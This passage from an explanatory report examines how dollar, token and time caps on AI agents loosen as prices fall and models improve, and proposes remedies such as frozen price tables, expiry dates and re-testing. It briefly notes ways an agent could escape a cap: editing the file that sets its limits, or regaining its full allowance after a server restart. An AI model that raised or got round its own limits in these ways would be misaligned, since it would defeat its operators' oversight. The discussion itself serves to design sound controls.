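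AISI's testing software, Inspect, accepts a limit in dollars or tokens. AISI's *Setting Limits* explains that users supply their own price table for a dollar limit and can write a token limit as a formula. Its sample prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Without caching, a $5 limit at those prices is the same as a 500,000-token limit that counts each input token as a fifth of an output token.

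Caching can still change how much work the cap allows, even when the model and its prices stay the same. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) tested agents at matching classical texts with their translations. For one agent, 85 percent of the 75 million input tokens came from the cache, so the work cost 2.03 dollars instead of about 8.30. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), a test of agents that write training tasks, the cache never worked for GLM-5.3, so its work cost 746.55 dollars instead of an estimated 168.20. In both cases, the costs with and without caching differ more than fourfold.

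An operator can remove this variation by counting cached input at the full input rate. Long runs then reach the cap much sooner. At Astra's prices, the 50-step run would count as 26.50 dollars instead of 4.45.

### Newer models do more with the same tokens

A token cap also loosens if the agent can switch to a newer model. In Denain's FrontierMath example, the tokens needed for the same score fell almost ninefold in eight months. But the drop in tokens per task is only part of the change.

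McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Every model used the same agent software, prompts and token budgets, which ran from 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. The researchers added earlier results on cybersecurity tasks and divided the improvement between generations into three parts:

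| Part of the improvement | What it measures | Benchmarks where newer models did better |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many tasks a model solves in at least two attempts | 6 of 6 |
| Reliability | How often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach | 5 of 6 |
| Efficiency | How many output tokens a solution takes | 4 of 6 |

On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, newer models didn't clearly use fewer tokens per solution, but they solved more of the problems and did so more reliably. An operator who lowers a token cap only to match the tokens saved on old tasks would therefore fail to account for the newer models' ability to do harder ones.

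AISI measured the combined effect on cybersecurity tasks. With a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. At that pace, a token cap that allows one-hour tasks today would allow tasks of nearly six hours a year later. For models from the most recent year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, so large token caps loosen faster than small ones.

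The pattern isn't universal, since AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the test. But *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds the same general tendency in that models trained with more computation score higher at any given token budget.

### Five ways to keep a cap steady

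Operators can combine several repairs, since each stops a different kind of drift:

| Repair | Drift it stops | Drift it leaves | What it costs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list of models | Switches to newer or cheaper models | Price cuts to models on the list | Testing before approval, and lost access to better models |
| Frozen price table | Price changes | More work per token from newer models | Maintaining the table, and a total that differs from the bill |
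| Token and time limits | Price changes, including free use | More capable or faster models | Tuning several limits, and more interrupted work |
| Expiry date | Neglect of an old cap | Changes before the date | Regular reviews, and stopped work if nobody renews the cap |
| Re-testing | Changes in performance on the tests | Unnoticed changes and untested abilities | Test runs and staff time |

OpenRouter lets an organization set approved models, approved hosts and a dollar limit in one rule. The list of hosts matters because the same open-weight model can cost several times as much on one host as on another. If an operator forgetfully leaves the model list empty, every model is allowed. If a seller retires the only approved model, the agent can't work until someone approves another.

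An operator who freezes prices in a table needs a rule for models that are missing from it. Inspect refuses to apply a dollar limit unless every model in the test has a price. Docker's program for running agents treats unpriced models as free and shows a warning, though users can supply their own prices. Refusal is safer for limiting capability, since the missing model may be the most capable one. If market prices rise above the frozen ones, the bill can exceed the cap, so an operator who also wants to limit spending needs a second cap at current prices.

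**Token and time limits.** An example in Docker's *Budget* stops a run after 50 cents, 100,000 tokens or 10 minutes of working time, whichever comes first. Agents that share a named budget draw on the same total, so an agent can't get a larger allowance by handing work to helpers. The operator has to edit the configuration file to raise a limit, and should make sure the agent can't access that file.

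Docker counts every token equally, including cached ones, so the agent from the 50-step example would pass 100,000 tokens after 10 steps, having written 5,000 of them. Ten steps cost about 49 cents with Astra, so the dollar and token limits stop the agent at nearly the same point. With GPT-6 Luna, ten steps cost about half a cent and 50 cents would pay for about 200 steps, but the token limit would still stop the agent after ten.

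Time limits don't depend on prices either, and they can substantially reduce how much an agent produces. In *AutoDataBench*, Kimi K3 spent 3.4 times as much when it had 180 minutes instead of the default, and produced about three times as many usable tasks. But a time limit allows more work when models get faster, or when the agent switches to a service such as Anthropic's fast mode. Docker and Inspect can both measure working time, which excludes some or all of the waiting. AISI advises also limiting clock time, because a run can last much longer than its working time.

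As a safety limit, Docker's cap has the same problem as Anthropic's session budgets: the last request can push spending over it. Docker also loses its running totals when the server restarts. This is more serious, because an agent that resumes an old conversation after a restart gets the full allowance again.

**Expiry dates.** An expired cap should stop new work until someone renews it; otherwise the date has no effect. If prices halve every three to five months, a three-month expiry usually limits the price drop between reviews to a factor of 1.5 to 2. The factor is about 3 for a new ability, whose price may initially fall at a rate of 75-fold a year. A sudden price cut can exceed either figure, as Luna's fivefold cut did in July 2026. An expiry date therefore works best as a backstop for changes that nobody noticed.

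Only a new test shows what the cap now permits, but testing can be expensive. *InferenceBench* puts the cost of evaluating one new agent in 12 runs at roughly $70 to $1,650, depending mostly on the model. Running 100 research tasks at the average costs in *Beyond Final Scores* would cost about $1,650 with GPT-5.5 and $9,000 with Opus 4.7.

McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded, so one set of long runs gave them the score at every smaller budget. An operator can do the same with dollars. Testing today at ten times the cap shows what the cap will permit if the model's prices fall tenfold. The runs could cost up to ten times as much, but the operator learns about the danger before the price cut. Brown similarly argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that preparedness frameworks, companies' plans for handling dangerous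 abilities, should account for realistic use with large amounts of computing.

The tests should use the same agent software and allow the same number of retries as the real work. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit more than one answer, scores rose by 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

Prices of open-weight models change too often for an operator to re-test the cap after every change. A frozen price table solves this because market prices no longer affect how much work the cap allows, so the operator needs to re-test only when a model or the agent software changes. The price indexes discussed earlier could help decide when to review the cap, but they are too unreliable to set the new amount.

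### Lower the cap or restrict the models?

Suppose a team lets an agent repair software overnight (all numbers here are invented). An engineer should supervise large changes, so the team wants the agent to complete at least 90 percent of small repairs but no more than 10 percent of large changes. The team has 100 test tasks of each kind and originally chose a 4-dollar cap with model A.

The seller then halves all of A's prices and releases a stronger model, B, at the new prices. The team re-tests A with a 4-dollar cap and B with a 2-dollar cap, recording the cost at which each attempt succeeds. The 200 runs of A cost at most 800 dollars in total and the 200 runs of B at most 400, apart from small overshoots of the caps.

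| Model and cap | Small repairs completed | Large changes completed |
|---|---|---|
| A, $4, before the price cut | 94% | 6% |
| A, $4, after the price cut | 96% | 21% |
| A, $2, after the price cut | 94% | 6% |
| B, $2 | 98% | 34% |
| B, $1 | 95% | 22% |
| B, $0.50 | 78% | 9% |

Lowering the cap to 2 dollars fixes the problem with A, because the agent gets exactly as many tokens as before. No cap meets both requirements for B. At 50 cents, B completes few enough large changes but too few small repairs. The team checks the caps in between and finds that B needs about 80 cents to complete 90 percent of the small repairs, but at that cap it also completes 17 percent of the large changes, which is too many.

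The team therefore approves only A, with a 2-dollar cap at A's new prices. It will keep using those prices to apply the cap, so that another price cut won't loosen it, and the cap will expire after three months. Because the test included only 100 large changes, A's true rate could be as high as 12 percent, but the team accepts that risk rather than pay for more runs.

The restriction costs the team money, because B does the small repairs about as well as A with a cap half as large. If the team had cared only about its bill, it would have switched to B and lowered the cap to 1 dollar.
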